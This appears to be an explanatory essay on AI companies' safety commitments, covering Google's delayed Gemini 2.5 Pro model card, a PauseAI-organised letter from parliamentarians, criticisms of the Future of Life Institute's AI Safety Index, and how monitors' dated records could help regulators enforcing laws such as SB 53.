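Google had promised at the Seoul summit to be open about how governments took part in its testing. It released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a model card. Fortune (2025) reported two weeks later that a Google spokesperson had not addressed questions about whether the British or American AI institute had tested the model. Google published a six-page model card about three weeks after the release and a longer report in late June.

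On 29 August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of breaking its Seoul commitments. The campaign group PauseAI had organised the letter, and its volunteers had emailed their representatives to ask for signatures. PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) makes three requests of the company:

- treat a model as deployed once the public can use it, even if the company calls it "experimental";
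- publish a timetable for the safety reports on all future models;
- name the government bodies and other outsiders that test each model, and say when they did so.

The longer report came out two months before the letter, so the letter cannot have caused it. Google had also said in May that it would publish such a report with the final version of the model. Earlier criticism in the press may have influenced the timing.

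The letter probably got one answer. On the day it came out, Google DeepMind told Nolan (2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*) that the British institute was among the outside testers of Gemini 2.5, a question the company had avoided in April. It did not say when the institute had tested the model or name the other testers, and it insisted that it was keeping its commitments.

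The request about deployment was still relevant six months later. Google published a model card with Gemini 3.1 Pro in February 2026, but if the Midas Project is right about Deep Think, the public had already been using the model for a week.

### Objections and replies

The graders choose the criteria. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the Future of Life Institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on catastrophic AI risk, and that several of its experts share its concerns. One indicator is whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it can be done safely. A company could reject that position and still test its models carefully.

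The institute's best defence is that it publishes its indicators, evidence and survey answers, so readers who dislike a criterion can ignore it and judge the rest. They cannot fully recalculate the grades, because the institute keeps each expert's marks confidential.

Mistral told Axios that the Index penalises companies that release their model weights, since businesses that use these models can add their own safety controls. This is a fair point about some of the tests of model behaviour, but it does not explain why Mistral has not published a framework, which would describe the checks Mistral itself makes before releasing the weights.

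**Companies may publish more without acting more safely.** The latest Index offers some support for this objection. Anthropic's grade for its safety framework rose from C+ to B-, and the experts considered the framework the most detailed of the nine. They also criticised Anthropic for abandoning its promise to pause development on its own if it could not make a model safe enough. A detailed framework can apparently outweigh a weaker promise in the grading.

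Companies also have an incentive to publish less demanding rules. Gallagher reports that Anthropic wrote a separate framework to comply with SB 53, while its more detailed policy remained voluntary. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said it had created "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that Anthropic's models lacked dangerous abilities.

Monitors accept much of this criticism. The Future of Life Institute says it cannot verify companies' claims and has to assume their official reports are true. eWEEK's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) warns readers not to treat the grades as certificates of how safely a particular model performs. Gallagher proposes adding independent audits and minimum standards that the companies do not write themselves. Published frameworks would still be useful, because auditors would need something to check.

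**A company's failure to answer a survey is not evidence of danger.** It may stay silent because its lawyers advise it to, it is short of staff, or it distrusts the people asking. Z.ai answered the 2026 survey and scored 0.88, while Alibaba Cloud did not answer and scored 0.87. The institute acknowledges that it often cannot tell a company that hides good practices from one that has none.

Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, told Axios that taking part "shows that they care" and that the survey was already affecting companies' internal discussions. He has an obvious interest in saying so. A better reply is that monitors can report silence without treating it as proof of anything else. They can accurately and usefully tell readers that xAI did not answer their questions about whistleblowing, but they would need other evidence to say that xAI does not protect whistleblowers.

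Tegmark said the purpose of the first edition, in 2024, was "not to shame anybody", according to an IEEE Spectrum article quoted in the forum post *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*. But in its two-page summary of the 2026 edition, the Future of Life Institute says its aim is "creating reputational pressure". If a grade is meant to damage a company's reputation, the institute has a greater duty to distinguish bad practice from missing information.

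### How a public record can help a regulator

Publishing a finding can still help after the news coverage ends. Companies often revise their safety frameworks, and an attorney general deciding whether a company broke SB 53 by not following its framework needs to know what the framework said on the day the company released the model. A monitor that saved a dated copy can provide that text. The Midas Project's complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex depended on the same kind of comparison between a company's framework and its conduct at release.

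Survey answers can also become evidence. Anthropic and Meta told the Future of Life Institute that they had fully implemented most of the policies and safeguards in their frameworks. If an investigation found otherwise, the attorney general could argue that these answers were misleading statements about compliance, which SB 53 prohibits.

Companies' answers can also help regulators investigate late incident reports. OpenAI told the institute that it had no written requirement to notify any outside body of serious incidents, although SB 53's 15-day reporting deadline already applied. OpenAI may have written such a rule since, but if a report were late, a regulator could ask how its staff were supposed to know about the deadline.

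A monitor's questions are useful even when a company does not answer them. If the monitor can show that it emailed the company about a problem on a particular date, the company will find it harder to persuade the European Commission that it was not negligent.

The grades are poor evidence because they are opinions averaged across many different questions. A regulator would need to obtain the documents behind them and check those independently. The institute makes this easier by listing the relevant parts of SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, Illinois's SB 315 and the EU Code of Practice alongside its evidence, although it does not claim to judge whether companies have broken these rules.

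A researcher whose jailbreak report has gone unanswered can add to this record without revealing the technique. The monitor needs the date of the report, the address the researcher sent it to, any reply, and a copy of the company's promise to deal with such reports. If the monitor then asks the company for comment and publishes the result, a regulator that opens a case years later will have a dated account from someone other than the researcher.
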